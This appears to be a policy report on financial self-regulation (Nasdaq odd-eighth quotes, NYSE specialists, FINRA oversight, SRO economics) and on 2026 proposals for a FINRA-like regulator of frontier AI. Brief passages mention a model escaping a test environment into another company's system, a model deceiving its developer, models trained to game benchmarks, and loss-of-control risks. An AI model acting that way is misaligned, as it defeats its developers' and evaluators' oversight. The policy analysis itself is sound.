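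The distinction between a Rule 17d-2 plan and a service contract helps assign responsibility for AI tests. If a developer hires a company to run a test, the developer should stay responsible for keeping its model contained, as Exchange B stays responsible for surveillance it buys from FINRA. The developer chose to run the test and knows best what the model can do. A government testing body is different because the developer may have no control over that body's computers. The two should therefore agree in writing, before the test, who will confirm that the environment is closed and who can stop the model. In both cases, a reasonable minimum would be a simple check by a second person, which Knight Capital did not have.

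Reporting is the weaker point. California's law defines a critical safety incident mainly by death, injury, catastrophic harm or a model's deception of its developer. A break-in that injured nobody and involved no deception would probably not count, even though other developers could learn from such a near miss. The company whose system the model entered might mistake it for an ordinary intrusion and report it, if at all, to a cybersecurity agency. Nor is the developer always the one to report an incident, since UK government testers reported one involving a Claude model, separate from Anthropic's four. A reporting rule for tests should therefore bind both the developer and whoever runs the test environment, and require them to use the same incident number.

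## Why an industry body may go easy on its members, and how government supervises it

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) can fail to police a member even when it has a clear duty to do so. The SEC has brought cases over such failures against the brokers' own regulator and two of the largest US exchanges. In each case, the SRO had seen signs of misconduct and done little about them. Economists have an explanation that does not depend on corruption or laziness, and it suggests how government supervision can help. But supervision takes time, and US courts are still deciding how much of it the Constitution requires.

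### The missing eighths on Nasdaq

In the early 1990s the NASD, FINRA's predecessor, owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded on it. These dealers, called market makers, quoted a price at which they would buy a stock and a higher price at which they would sell it. The gap between the best buying and selling prices, called the spread, is a cost to investors. Dealers quoted most stocks in eighths of a dollar, so the spread could be as narrow as 12.5 cents. An investor who bought 100 shares and immediately sold them would lose $12.50 at that spread, or $25 at a 25-cent spread.

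*Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) examined 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks. In 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never quoted a price ending in an odd eighth, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜. They almost always quoted in quarters, which kept the spread at 25 cents or more. Trading volume and the other usual influences on spreads did not explain this, and Christie and Schultz asked whether dealers were implicitly colluding.

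Newspapers reported the study on May 26 and 27, 1994. *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-8th Quotes* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994) reports that on May 27, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began using odd eighths much more often, and average spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. The NASD's chief operating officer, Richard Ketchum, told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that the original study was irresponsible and slanderous.

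The NASD had known about the practice for years. In a 1996 report, the SEC described a June 1990 meeting of the NASD's Trading Committee, where one member called the practice an "ethic" among dealers. Others said that anyone who narrowed a spread could expect people to call and ask why. The committee left the matter to a dealers' trade association. In 1992 a senior NASD executive described the missing odd eighths and the peer pressure in a memo, and recommended protecting dealers who offered better prices. Top management received the memo but did not investigate.

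The economist Paul Godek offered an innocent explanation in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*. Brokers often sent orders to a favored dealer, who matched the best price on the market regardless of their own quote, so dealers gained little by quoting better prices. This may explain why competition was weak, but it doesn't explain why dealers harassed those who did compete. The SEC also found that the same dealers used odd and even eighths about equally on Instinet, a private trading system whose prices did not affect what the public paid. The Justice Department found no evidence that all the dealers had met and agreed on the practice, but the SEC considered the practice harmful even without such an agreement.

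Dealers had a great deal of power inside the NASD. Committees made up largely of members decided whether its staff could bring a disciplinary case, and then judged the case. Dealers disliked brokers who made heavy use of a system that automatically filled small orders at the dealers' quoted prices. The NASD was strict with these brokers, setting up a phone line for reporting them and sending examiners to inspect them. Its New York committees, made up largely of people from dealer firms, delayed or restricted applications from firms that seemed likely to trade this way.

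The NASD was much less interested in dealers who refused to trade at the prices they had quoted. It brought only six such cases between 1991 and 1994 against firms that also belonged to the New York exchange, a group that included the largest firms. In 1995, after learning that the SEC was concerned, it brought 13.

The NASD settled without admitting or denying the findings. It gave people from outside the industry a majority on its board, put regulation and the Nasdaq market into separate subsidiaries, and stopped letting committees of members decide whether to bring cases. Professional hearing officers would now preside over disciplinary hearings, although industry members still made up most of each panel. The NASD also committed $100 million over five years to better surveillance and more staff. The SEC acknowledged that it too had been responsible for overseeing the market.

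### Specialists at the New York Stock Exchange

Trading in each stock on the New York Stock Exchange used to go through a specialist, a firm that was supposed to match customers' orders and trade for itself only when the market needed it. Suppose one customer wanted to sell at $20 and another was willing to buy at $20.05. Instead of matching them, the specialist could buy from the first, sell to the second and keep five cents a share, which is called interpositioning. Or it could trade ahead, filling one customer's order from its own account and leaving the other with a worse price.

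Specialists did this on a large scale between 1999 and 2003 and cost customers more than $158 million, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange, Inc* (2005). The exchange had a computer system for detecting trading ahead, but its settings made it miss most cases. It raised an alert only if a customer's order had been on the specialist's screen for 90 seconds, later reduced to 60, and the specialist's quoted spread was at least 6.25 cents. The smallest possible price step had once been 6.25 cents, but the exchange kept that threshold for nearly a year and a half after the step fell to one cent.

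Staff generally reviewed each firm's alerts for one random day a month, and usually looked at no more than three alerts. In 1996, the exchange's internal auditors recommended covering a whole week. The surveillance department agreed but did not make the change until June 2002.

The system still produced almost 4,000 alerts between 1999 and 2002. Analysts judged about three-quarters of the alerts they reviewed to be likely violations, but they sent only about 200 to investigators. The investigators tended to accept the firms' written explanations that the trades were clerical errors, even though trading ahead took several more keystrokes than matching two customers' orders. They dropped one case because the customer had lost only $37. Over the four years, the exchange issued 24 fines, totaling about $17,500, for these violations, and investigators referred none of them to its enforcement division.

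The SEC had already faulted the exchange for something similar in 1999, when it found that the exchange had failed for years to stop illegal trading by brokers on its floor and had learned of one scheme from federal prosecutors. The SEC ordered it to watch everyone on the floor more closely, including specialists. The exchange itself eventually uncovered the extent of interpositioning, in a study it began in June 2002. All seven specialist firms later settled, giving up the $158 million and paying $90 million in penalties. A 2009 decision in the SEC's case against several individual specialists found that they had broken exchange rules but cleared them of fraud.

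The SEC (2005) censured the exchange. It decided not to seek a fine because the exchange had set aside $20 million for an outside auditor to check its regulatory work every two years through 2011.

### The Chicago Board Options Exchange

The Chicago Board Options Exchange (CBOE) actively helped a member that was under investigation, the Charles Schwab-owned brokerage optionsXpress, according to The Japan Times' *SEC fines Chicago exchange for regulatory lapses* (2013). In February 2009, CBOE received a complaint that a customer of the firm might be breaking the short-selling rules in Regulation SHO, which required anyone who sold shares to deliver them, generally within three days. CBOE's staff had no formal training on the regulation, and the exchange had not made sure that they read it. They did not know how to tell whether a delivery had failed, and they closed the case later that year.

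When the SEC began its own investigation in December 2009, CBOE failed to hand over information the agency requested. CBOE also supplied information for the firm's written argument against being charged, and edited the draft. The SEC (2013) said some of these contributions were inaccurate and misleading. CBOE settled for $6 million without admitting or denying the findings. This was the first time the SEC had fined an exchange for failing as a regulator.

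### Why members prefer fewer investigations

In *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005) give a theoretical reason to expect an SRO to be lenient. In their model, a broker invests a customer's money. The customer can't see how well the investment did, so the broker can report a poor result and keep the difference. The SRO decides how often to investigate and how heavily to fine brokers who cheat, and it aims to make its members as well off as possible.

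Suppose a broker gains 10 by cheating and pays 50 if caught. If the SRO investigates one case in ten, the average penalty for cheating is 5, so the broker still gains 5 on average. To remove that incentive, the chance of detection must be at least 10 ÷ 50, or 20%.

If the SRO investigates less often than that, the customer can still keep the broker honest by paying a bonus for a good result. The table shows how this would work if each investigation cost 15 and customers paid for it through their fees.

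| Chance of investigation | Average penalty for cheating | Bonus needed | Average cost of investigation | Total cost to customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 10% | 5 | 5 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| 20% | 10 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Customers would choose 20%, but brokers would rather have no investigations because the bonus is income to them. Competition between brokers does not solve this, because customers would know that a broker who offered to work for a smaller bonus had a reason to cheat. By controlling enforcement, the SRO lets its members charge more, much as a monopoly would, even though they compete with each other.

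In the full model, which is less simplified than this example, brokers also dislike risk and high bonuses drive some customers away. The SRO may then want some investigations, but still fewer than customers would choose.

The result changes if the government can investigate too. In the model, the government moves after the SRO and adds investigations if it thinks there are too few. Its investigations cost more because it knows less about the industry, and customers pay for them. If the government steps in, the SRO's members lose the bonuses anyway, and the extra cost drives away customers. The SRO therefore does better to investigate just enough to keep the government out.

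Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, turned this into a game for laboratory experiments. One participant played the SRO and chose no, low or high investigation. Another played the government, saw that choice and then chose its own level of investigation. In the basic version, "low" meant investigating 32% of cases and "high" 67%. Each cell below shows the SRO's payoff, then the government's, which represents customers' interests.

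| | Government: none | Government: low | Government: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRO: none | 10, 1 | 14, 4 | 8, 6 |
| SRO: low | 17, 7 | 10, 9 | 0, 7 |
| SRO: high | 11, 13 | 0, 10 | 0, 9 |

The SRO's highest payoff is 17, which it gets when it chooses a low level of investigation and the government does none. But if the SRO chooses low, the government does better by adding some investigations of its own, and the SRO gets 10. If the SRO chooses none, the government chooses high and the SRO gets 8. If the SRO chooses high, the government stays out and the SRO gets 11.

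Participants behaved much as the theory predicts. This is good evidence that people can reason one step ahead in a game with known payoffs. It is weaker evidence about real SROs, which may not know what the government would do.

The threat also has to be believable. In the earlier example, a government investigation that cost 60 would cost customers more than the bonuses it saved them, so the government would not investigate. An SRO that knew this could ignore the threat.

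### What the model leaves out

The NASD fits part of the theory well, since it brought more cases against dealers once it knew the SEC was watching. But the model doesn't distinguish between members, and the NASD was lenient with dealers and strict with brokers the dealers disliked. The model also doesn't explain why CBOE's investigators didn't understand the rule they were enforcing. An exchange that wanted to investigate as little as possible might leave its staff untrained, but so might a badly managed one.

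In their later paper *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (2007), DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty point out another drawback. Customers can also punish dishonest brokers by taking their business elsewhere. If SRO investigations replace some of this pressure, brokers can gain at customers' expense.

Scandals and theory reveal little about how well an SRO does its ordinary work. The best-known figures on brokers come from *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, a 2019 study by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru that used FINRA's published disciplinary records. It found that about 7% of financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that these advisers were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those who lost their jobs had a new one in the industry within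 a year.

These numbers suggest that FINRA lets many people who are likely to cause more harm stay in the industry. They do not show that a government agency would have removed more of them, because the study has no comparable group under another regulator. FINRA also made the study possible by publishing the records.

Since 2010, the law has required the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review the SEC's supervision of FINRA every three years. A review published in December 2021 concluded that the SEC could do more to achieve its goals for overseeing FINRA.

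### The case for self-regulation

The number of firms alone makes it hard for a government agency to oversee them all itself. In 1996 there were about 8,500 brokers with more than 62,000 branch offices and 530,600 registered representatives, according to the SEC (1996). FINRA's members pay for their own examinations, so Congress does not have to fund them each year.

The SEC gave other reasons for self-regulation even in its report on the NASD's failures. People in the industry understand complicated products and practices, so they should be able to respond quickly when something goes wrong. An SRO can also enforce ethical standards that go beyond the law, so FINRA may be able to discipline a broker that behaves badly without breaking any statute.

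An SRO may be reluctant to act, but a government agency may miss abuses, as the SEC did with Madoff and Stanford. The Los Angeles Times' *For NYSE Unit, It's Get Tough or Get Out* reports critics' complaints that the New York exchange rarely uncovered major abuses first. It notes that the SEC and the NASD drew the same criticism after New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, led the investigations into stock analysts and mutual funds.

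The law professor Saule Omarova thinks self-regulation could do much more. *Wall Street as Community of Fate* (Omarova, 2011) describes securities SROs as almost government bodies, which do labor-intensive work that the SEC has handed to them. Omarova would have the financial industry take responsibility for preventing crises, because firms can follow risks across borders and see new products before regulators do.

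Omarova also argues that the financial industry has too little reason to do this. She compares it with nuclear power and chemicals, where firms came to see themselves as a "community of fate" because one company's disaster could ruin them all. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US nuclear operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants. Financial firms are more varied and may expect the government to rescue them in a crisis. Omarova thinks regulation could change these incentives, but her proposal depends on government pressure rather than goodwill.

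### How the SEC supervises SROs

The SEC began with much less power over SROs than it has now. William O. Douglas, who chaired it in the late 1930s, said exchanges should take the lead while the government kept a shotgun "behind the door", as quoted by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Before 1975, if an SRO neglected its duties, the SEC could generally do little except write a new rule or end the SRO's registration, which was too drastic for most cases. In 1966 it began proceedings to end the registration of the small San Francisco Mining Exchange, but closing the New York exchange for neglect was hardly a realistic threat.

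Congress gave the SEC a wider choice in the Securities Acts Amendments of 1975. The SEC now has four main powers.

**Approving rules.** An SRO must file almost every rule change with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. The SEC normally has 45 days to approve the change, reject it or begin a longer review, which can bring the total to 240 days. Some routine changes take effect on filing, though the SEC can suspend them within 60 days. The requirement covers large and small matters. In 1996 the NASD had to file its plan to separate regulation from the Nasdaq market (SEC, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Notice of Filing and Order Granting Temporary Accelerated Approval* (1996)). In 2026 an options exchange owned by Cboe had to file a proposal for a mechanism to prevent trades at extreme prices when quotes are unusually far apart (SEC (2026)).

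**Changing rules.** The SEC can also add to, amend or delete an SRO's rules without the SRO's consent, but this power has limits. In 1990 a federal appeals court struck down an SEC rule on shareholders' voting rights that would have applied through the exchanges, because Congress had not given the SEC authority over that subject.

A member that an SRO has disciplined can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. One of the seven specialist firms challenged a New York exchange decision this way in the SEC's *In the Matter of the Application of SIG Specialists, Inc* (2005). Appeals protect members from unfair treatment, but customers can't use them to challenge an SRO's failure to investigate or bring a case.

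**Sanctioning SROs.** The SEC can censure an SRO, limit its activities, or suspend or revoke its registration. It can also act against the people in charge. In 2005 the chief executive of the National Stock Exchange, David Colker, agreed to pay $100,000 for failing to enforce one of the exchange's rules, according to the SEC (2005). Having to pay personally may deter managers more than a fine on the exchange, which its owners or members ultimately pay for.

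Sanctions have not always prevented further problems. A 2014 order was the SEC's fourth enforcement action against the New York exchange in 15 years. Earlier penalties may have been too mild, or the SEC may have been paying closer attention to an exchange it already distrusted.

### The constitutional limit

The SEC's supervision also helps keep SROs legal. The US Constitution gives government power to public officials, and the Supreme Court has long been wary of laws that give it to private companies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let the producers of most of the country's coal help set wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later it upheld another coal law, under which producers could propose minimum prices but a government commission made the decisions. A private body can therefore help regulate an industry if it remains subordinate to a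 government agency.

Alpine Securities, a Utah broker, used this principle to challenge FINRA. In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered Alpine expelled for misusing customers' money, and told it to stop the misconduct while it appealed. FINRA later accused Alpine of disobeying the order to stop and began a faster proceeding to expel it. An expulsion under this process could take effect before the SEC reviewed it. A broker generally can't do business with the public unless it belongs to FINRA, so Alpine might have had to close before the SEC could decide whether FINRA was right.

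In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* that it was probably unconstitutional for FINRA to expel a member before the SEC could review the decision. The court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had done so or the time for seeking review had passed. The preliminary ruling was much narrower than Alpine wanted. FINRA could continue its case against Alpine, and the court did not decide whether the rest of FINRA's work was lawful. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025.

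Later that month, the Supreme Court was more sympathetic to private bodies in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, a case about telephone subsidies. A private company estimates how much money the subsidy program needs, but the Federal Communications Commission appoints the company's board and approves its estimates. The court upheld the arrangement because the company only advises the agency, which makes the final decisions. It then told lower courts to reconsider their conflicting decisions on the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private body that writes and enforces safety rules for racing.

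The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market advocacy group, wants courts to go further and argues that FINRA should not exist in its present form. Its lawyer argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) that people who enforce federal law must be officers appointed as the Constitution prescribes, which FINRA's staff are not. The group made the same argument in a 2026 brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. *Alpine* did not settle this question. If a court accepted the argument, SEC approval might not be enough to save FINRA, because the objection concerns who holds the power rather than who reviews its use.

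The legally safest design is for an agency to review every important decision before it takes effect, but this is also the slowest. The Cato Institute describes this as the central difficulty of copying FINRA for AI. A private body that the government supervises loosely may hold public power without being accountable for it, while close supervision brings the delays and procedures that self-regulation was meant to avoid. Cato opposes much regulation on principle, but the history since 1975 supports this point.

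The conflict is worse for some tasks than for others. An SRO can publish a test method or examine a member without taking anything away from anyone, so a court is less likely to object if an agency reviews the work only afterward. A court is more likely to require review before an SRO expels a member, because the expulsion may be impossible to undo.

### A body with about a dozen members

An SRO for frontier developers would have far fewer members than FINRA, which has thousands. If a dozen members shared the cost equally, each would pay more than 8% of the SRO's budget. If fees depended on revenue, a few companies would pay most of it. FINRA loses little income when it expels a small broker, but an AI body that expelled a large developer could lose much of its income and some of the expertise it was set up to use.

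A panel of members would also have trouble judging another member fairly. Every panelist from the industry would work for a competitor of the accused company, and that competitor might also be its investor or its supplier of computing power. The NASD's history suggests that such a panel could be too harsh as well as too lenient. Established developers could go easy on each other while writing entry requirements that a new company, or one that releases open-weight models, would struggle to meet. An AI industry body would therefore need independent staff to decide which cases to bring, and judges from outside the industry.

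A small group of developers could also settle into a bad habit without agreeing to it. If every developer normally tested a new model for two weeks before release, one that took two months would lose sales and might make its rivals look careless. Staff who move between the companies could come to regard two weeks as the professional standard, as Nasdaq dealers did with quoting prices in quarters of a dollar.

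Outsiders discovered the Nasdaq practice because anyone could study the quotes. Much of the equivalent information about AI, such as failed safety tests and near misses, is in developers' private files. If an AI industry body kept its members' reports confidential, researchers like Christie and Schultz would find it very hard to discover a problem. The body could instead publish enough for researchers to compare companies, such as how long each one tested a model and how many serious faults it found, while withholding details that would help an attacker.

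The SEC needed help because it could not examine thousands of brokers, but an agency could examine a dozen AI developers itself, so staffing is a weak argument for an AI SRO. Expertise is a better one, since developers know their unreleased models best and can pay specialists more than the government does. However, the government's lack of expertise would also weaken its threat to step in, because an agency that can't test a model without the SRO's help can't tell whether the SRO is doing too little. The agency would need its own team able to repeat some of the SRO's tests, even if the SRO did most of the work.

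Competition between several SROs would not necessarily help. Cato favors several specialized private bodies, each under a different agency, but acknowledges that developers might look for the most lenient one. *Competition among Exchanges and Enforcement Policy* models two profit-seeking SROs whose customers cannot tell how good their monitoring is, and finds that each relaxes enforcement to attract business. This danger would be smaller if the law assigned each body a separate subject and developers could not choose between them.

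The SEC's procedure for routine rule changes could let an AI body update its test methods quickly. The body could start using a new test for cyberattack skills as soon as it filed the method with its supervising agency, which could suspend the test later. But the body should wait for the agency's review before expelling a developer, as *Alpine* suggests.

The hardest case is a model that seems dangerous enough to stop today. Halting it during a months-long appeal could cost the developer billions of dollars if the SRO was wrong, but leaving it in use could harm the public. It would be simpler to give the agency the power to order a short emergency halt on the SRO's advice, followed by a quick hearing. A public official would then make the decision, but the agency would need staff who understood the evidence and were available at short notice.

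## Proposals for a self-regulatory organization for AI

In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies thought the government had overreacted, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). By mid-July the White House was reviewing a plan for an AI regulator modeled on FINRA, an idea Thomas had proposed as a law student less than three months earlier.

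Several companies had published their own designs by then. OpenAI and Anthropic would have a government agency oversee developers, with no industry body in between. The designs that include a self-regulatory organization (SRO) would mostly enroll the developers of the most capable models, leaving out the software company and the employer in the hiring example.

### Thomas's two designs

In April 2026 Thomas proposed that Congress create a new agency and have it recognize the Frontier Model Forum as the SRO for developers. The main reason was competition, because a developer that spends longer on safety tests releases its model later and loses customers. Each developer therefore has a reason to cut its tests, even if all of them would rather be careful. Mandatory membership would hold them to the same rules. The law creating the SRO would also protect them from antitrust law, which restricts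 agreements between competitors.

For example, if a new model scored above a set level on a test of its ability to help with biological weapons, the developer would have to run more safety tests before releasing it. If the developer released it anyway, the SRO could suspend the model and impose a fine. If the SRO did nothing, the agency could go to court itself.

Thomas (2026) revised this plan in July in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*. Members would now elect the industry's representatives on the board instead of having one seat each, which would make it harder for one company to push through rules that hurt its rivals. Independent governors would outnumber the industry's by two or three, much as FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. A new independent governor would need majority support from both groups. The government could veto the choice, but only the board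 could remove a governor.

Thomas wants this protection because, after the Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so political independence has to come from the SRO's board. But the less control the president has over the board, the stronger the Washington Legal Foundation's objection that only properly appointed officers may enforce federal law.

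The supervisor would grow out of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. It could demand a rule from the SRO by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate. As in DeMarzo and colleagues' model, this threat has to be believable, and CAISI may not be ready to carry it out. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months. The administration had replaced its original choice for the job because of that person's past work for Anthropic. If CAISI rules out people who have worked for developers, it will struggle to find anyone who understands their models.

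The SRO's staff would audit everything from a developer's choice of training data to its monitoring after release, and test models that a company uses only internally. Thomas expects members to support enforcement because each rule burdens some of them more than others, so some members always gain when the SRO enforces it. That may be too optimistic, since Nasdaq's dealers also competed with each other, but they all gained from wide spreads and protected them together.

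Thomas's April proposal would have funded the SRO with fees from developers. The July plan instead charges companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. This would reduce any one developer's influence over the budget, but Google would keep some because it both sells computing power and develops frontier models. Deployers would also help pay for the SRO through higher prices, but would have no vote in it. Brokers had a similar complaint about the consolidated audit trail.

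### Google, Hassabis and the Treasury-backed plan

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes an SRO called a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. It would start with annual "procedural" audits, in which an outside firm checks whether a developer has followed its own published safety framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily. Later, the FARO would adopt common technical standards, and auditors could test models against them. Google's summary, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), calls the audits voluntary, whereas FINRA's members cannot refuse an examination.

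The company could address the auditor's findings before the report was final, and the report would then go to the FARO in confidence. Confidentiality would protect trade secrets and keep dangerous details from spreading, but it would also prevent outside researchers, like those who noticed the missing eighths on Nasdaq, from seeing the reports.

Google would let either the FARO or the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government standards body, decide which models count as frontier models in the long run. Thomas would give that decision to the supervisor, because existing members could otherwise define the term to suit themselves.

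Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a similar plan in July, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It proposes a standards body that would define frontier models by their scores on a set of benchmarks. Developers would at first submit models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. An executive order from June already asked them to give the government early access on similar terms, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States.

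The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter. Eventually it would write its own tests and keep them from developers, who could otherwise train their models to do well on them. Hassabis would also let the body coordinate a slowdown in development if the danger became serious enough. The other designs do not mention this power, which would probably need explicit protection from antitrust law.

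Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the plan that reached the White House. Claims Journal reports that the new regulator would answer to the SEC, and that AI companies and Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks would help set its standards. It was unclear what tests the regulator would run, who would pay for it, or what the SEC would do. The SEC has more experience with SROs than any other agency, but Thomas points out that it lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

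President Trump had not reviewed the plan when the report appeared. In August, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) listed Senator Dave McCormick among the supporters of a FINRA for AI. In early September, Joseph Hoefer of the firm Monument Advocacy wrote in the Washington Examiner that the administration was still "reportedly considering" one (*Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd*, 2026). Later that month, the White House reached an accord with developers that relied on voluntary commitments.

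### How OpenAI and Anthropic differ

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would make CAISI a permanent agency funded by Congress. Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, the most capable models would have to go through its tests before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a model, and the developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. A future Congress could therefore weaken the system just by cutting CAISI's budget.

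Anthropic (2026) offers lawmakers a choice of stronger powers. An agency could fine a developer, stop it from releasing more models until it corrected a violation, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, the law could let the agency act only on specific violations and require it to go to court for any penalty. The violations include a missing risk report, giving an evaluator too little access, and releasing a model after the developer's own assessment or an outside evaluator has found a significant risk of catastrophe. An agency limited to such violations could not act on its own opinion of the risk, so a lenient evaluator could keep it from acting against a dangerous model.

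| Proposal | Companies covered | Funding | Board | Government supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas (July) | Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations; foreign developers must comply but cannot vote | Charge on providers of computing power | Independent majority; members elect the industry's governors | New agency built from CAISI |
| Google | Developers of frontier models, at first using the 10^26 threshold | Industry | Independent directors and industry representatives | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency |
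| Hassabis | Developers whose models reach set benchmark scores | Mostly industry | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Federal, but no agency named |
| Treasury-backed plan | Developers of top models; details unclear | Unclear | Unclear | SEC |
| OpenAI | Developers of the most capable models | Congress | None, since CAISI is a public body | CAISI itself, under a cabinet-level official |
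| Anthropic | Developers that use more than 10^25 operations and have over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Public or pooled money for evaluators; agency's budget not specified | None | A government agency, not named |

### What the designs ask of deployers

Most of these plans say little about companies that use someone else's model.

| Proposal | Power over a model's release | Duties for deployers | Status |
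|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas | SRO sets required tests; SRO or supervisor can enforce them | Use registered open-weight models and certified foreign ones | Academic proposal; needs a statute |
| Google | Developer attests that it followed its own framework; tests against common standards may come later | Existing law, plus new rules on matters such as children's chatbots | Company proposal |
| Hassabis | Voluntary tests, later a condition of sale | None | Personal proposal |
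| Treasury-backed plan | Unclear | None reported | Under White House review in July |
| OpenAI | Required tests, but no power to block | None directly; federal agencies avoid untested models | Company proposal |
| Anthropic | Several options for blocking a release | Security for those with privileged access to a model | Company proposal |

Google would mostly rely on existing law for everyday uses of AI, on the principle that something illegal without AI is illegal with it. It supports "meaningful human oversight in critical employment decisions", which would help applicants rejected by the hiring agent, but proposes no specific rule to require it.

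OpenAI's proposal would put indirect pressure on some deployers. Federal agencies would stop using frontier systems that had not gone through a recognized safety evaluation, and would stop buying products built on them for sensitive work. A software company that wanted government customers would therefore have to choose an evaluated model. The evaluations would cover the system as the agency uses it, including its safeguards, so they might reveal problems that tests of the model alone had missed.

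Anthropic would require anyone with privileged access to a model, such as access to a version without its usual safeguards, to protect it as carefully as the danger warrants. Most software companies don't have such access. Anthropic would also limit any federal override of state law to specific matters such as testing for catastrophic risk. States could still regulate hiring tools, and applicants could still sue under state law.

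### Registering open-weight models

Thomas asks the most of deployers. Foreign developers of open-weight models may have no reason to follow US rules, so Thomas would regulate the American companies that deploy their models. The supervisor would test open-weight models at public expense and keep a registry of those that passed. Companies could deploy only registered models. Each company would also have to attest, under penalty, that it had not trained the model further in a way that weakened its safeguards or made it more dangerous. If a model failed the test, someone could propose a fix and pay for a second test.

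A similar rule would apply to foreign models that run on their developers' servers. Cloud companies, resellers and deployers could offer access only to versions the SRO had certified.

Suppose the software company in the hiring example builds its agent on a Chinese open-weight model. It finds the model in the registry, trains it on old job applications, and signs the statement. Further training can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards, so an honest company would have to test the model again before signing, and a small one might not know how. Knight Capital's chief executive also signed a certificate based on an incomplete review. The statement would be more reliable if the supervisor gave companies a standard test to run on the adapted model.

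Thomas accepts that these rules would reach businesses better than individuals, and argues that businesses account for most of the use and much of the risk. The registry is also meant for catastrophic risks, so a registered model could still power a biased hiring agent, and the company selling the agent could truthfully sign the statement.

### Should ordinary deployers belong to the SRO?

Hoefer would limit membership to frontier developers and exclude "ordinary deployers", startups that use another company's model, and researchers who experiment with open systems. This makes sense because the SRO's purpose would be to find out whether a new model could help someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen, and an employer that uses an AI agent for hiring has nothing to contribute. Deployers also have little in common with each other. A hospital, a bank and a bakery may all use the same chatbot,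 but they could hardly write a rulebook together, and the hospital and the bank already have regulators that know their work.

The case for including deployers is that they resemble FINRA's members, the firms that deal with the public, more closely than developers do. An SRO made up of a dozen developers would copy FINRA's legal structure without serving the same purpose, and it would leave out the deployers, which are too numerous for any agency to inspect.

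Leaving deployers out also affects which harms get attention. Google's paper assigns the dangers of frontier models to a new regulator and most other harms to existing law. Tech Policy Press' *Google’s AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues that, in doing so, Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem. The same criticism applies to the other developers' plans, which focus on severe risks from the most capable models.

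Compulsory membership for every deployer would be unworkable. It makes more sense for software companies that build products for important decisions, such as hiring and lending. These companies are in a recognizable line of business, sell to many organizations, and could plausibly agree on how to test their products. None of the six designs includes them. If lawmakers wanted an SRO for these companies, it would probably have to be separate from the one for frontier developers, because its members would need different expertise and would often be the developers' customers.

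### Several private regulators

The Cato Institute would divide an AI SRO by type of risk. A private body for cyberattack risks would answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks would answer to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would decide which models they covered and set a minimum standard for all of them. The private bodies would write and run the tests, but an agency would have to make or promptly review any decision to punish a developer or stop a release.

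Cato's plan would give each body a supervisor that already knows its subject and would spare single-purpose models from irrelevant tests. But a general-purpose model may pose several kinds of risk, so its developer would have to satisfy several bodies. It is also unclear which existing agency would supervise tests for loss of control, in which an AI system acts on its own in ways people can't stop.

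Dean Ball, a policy analyst and former White House adviser, favors private regulators that compete for members. Supporters call this approach "private governance". In Thomas's account, the government certifies the regulators, and developers that join one get protection from lawsuits. If one member's safety failure causes the government to decertify the regulator, every member loses that protection, so developers should want to join a strict regulator with careful members.

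Thomas doubts that this would work for a regulator with only a few members, because they would put less pressure on one another. The legal protection may also give developers little incentive to prevent a catastrophe. Thomas points out that they already discount liability for catastrophes, since the damage could far exceed what they could pay. The protection is worth more against ordinary claims, such as those of rejected job applicants. Depending on how the law was written, the protection could leave those applicants with only the software company or the employer to sue.

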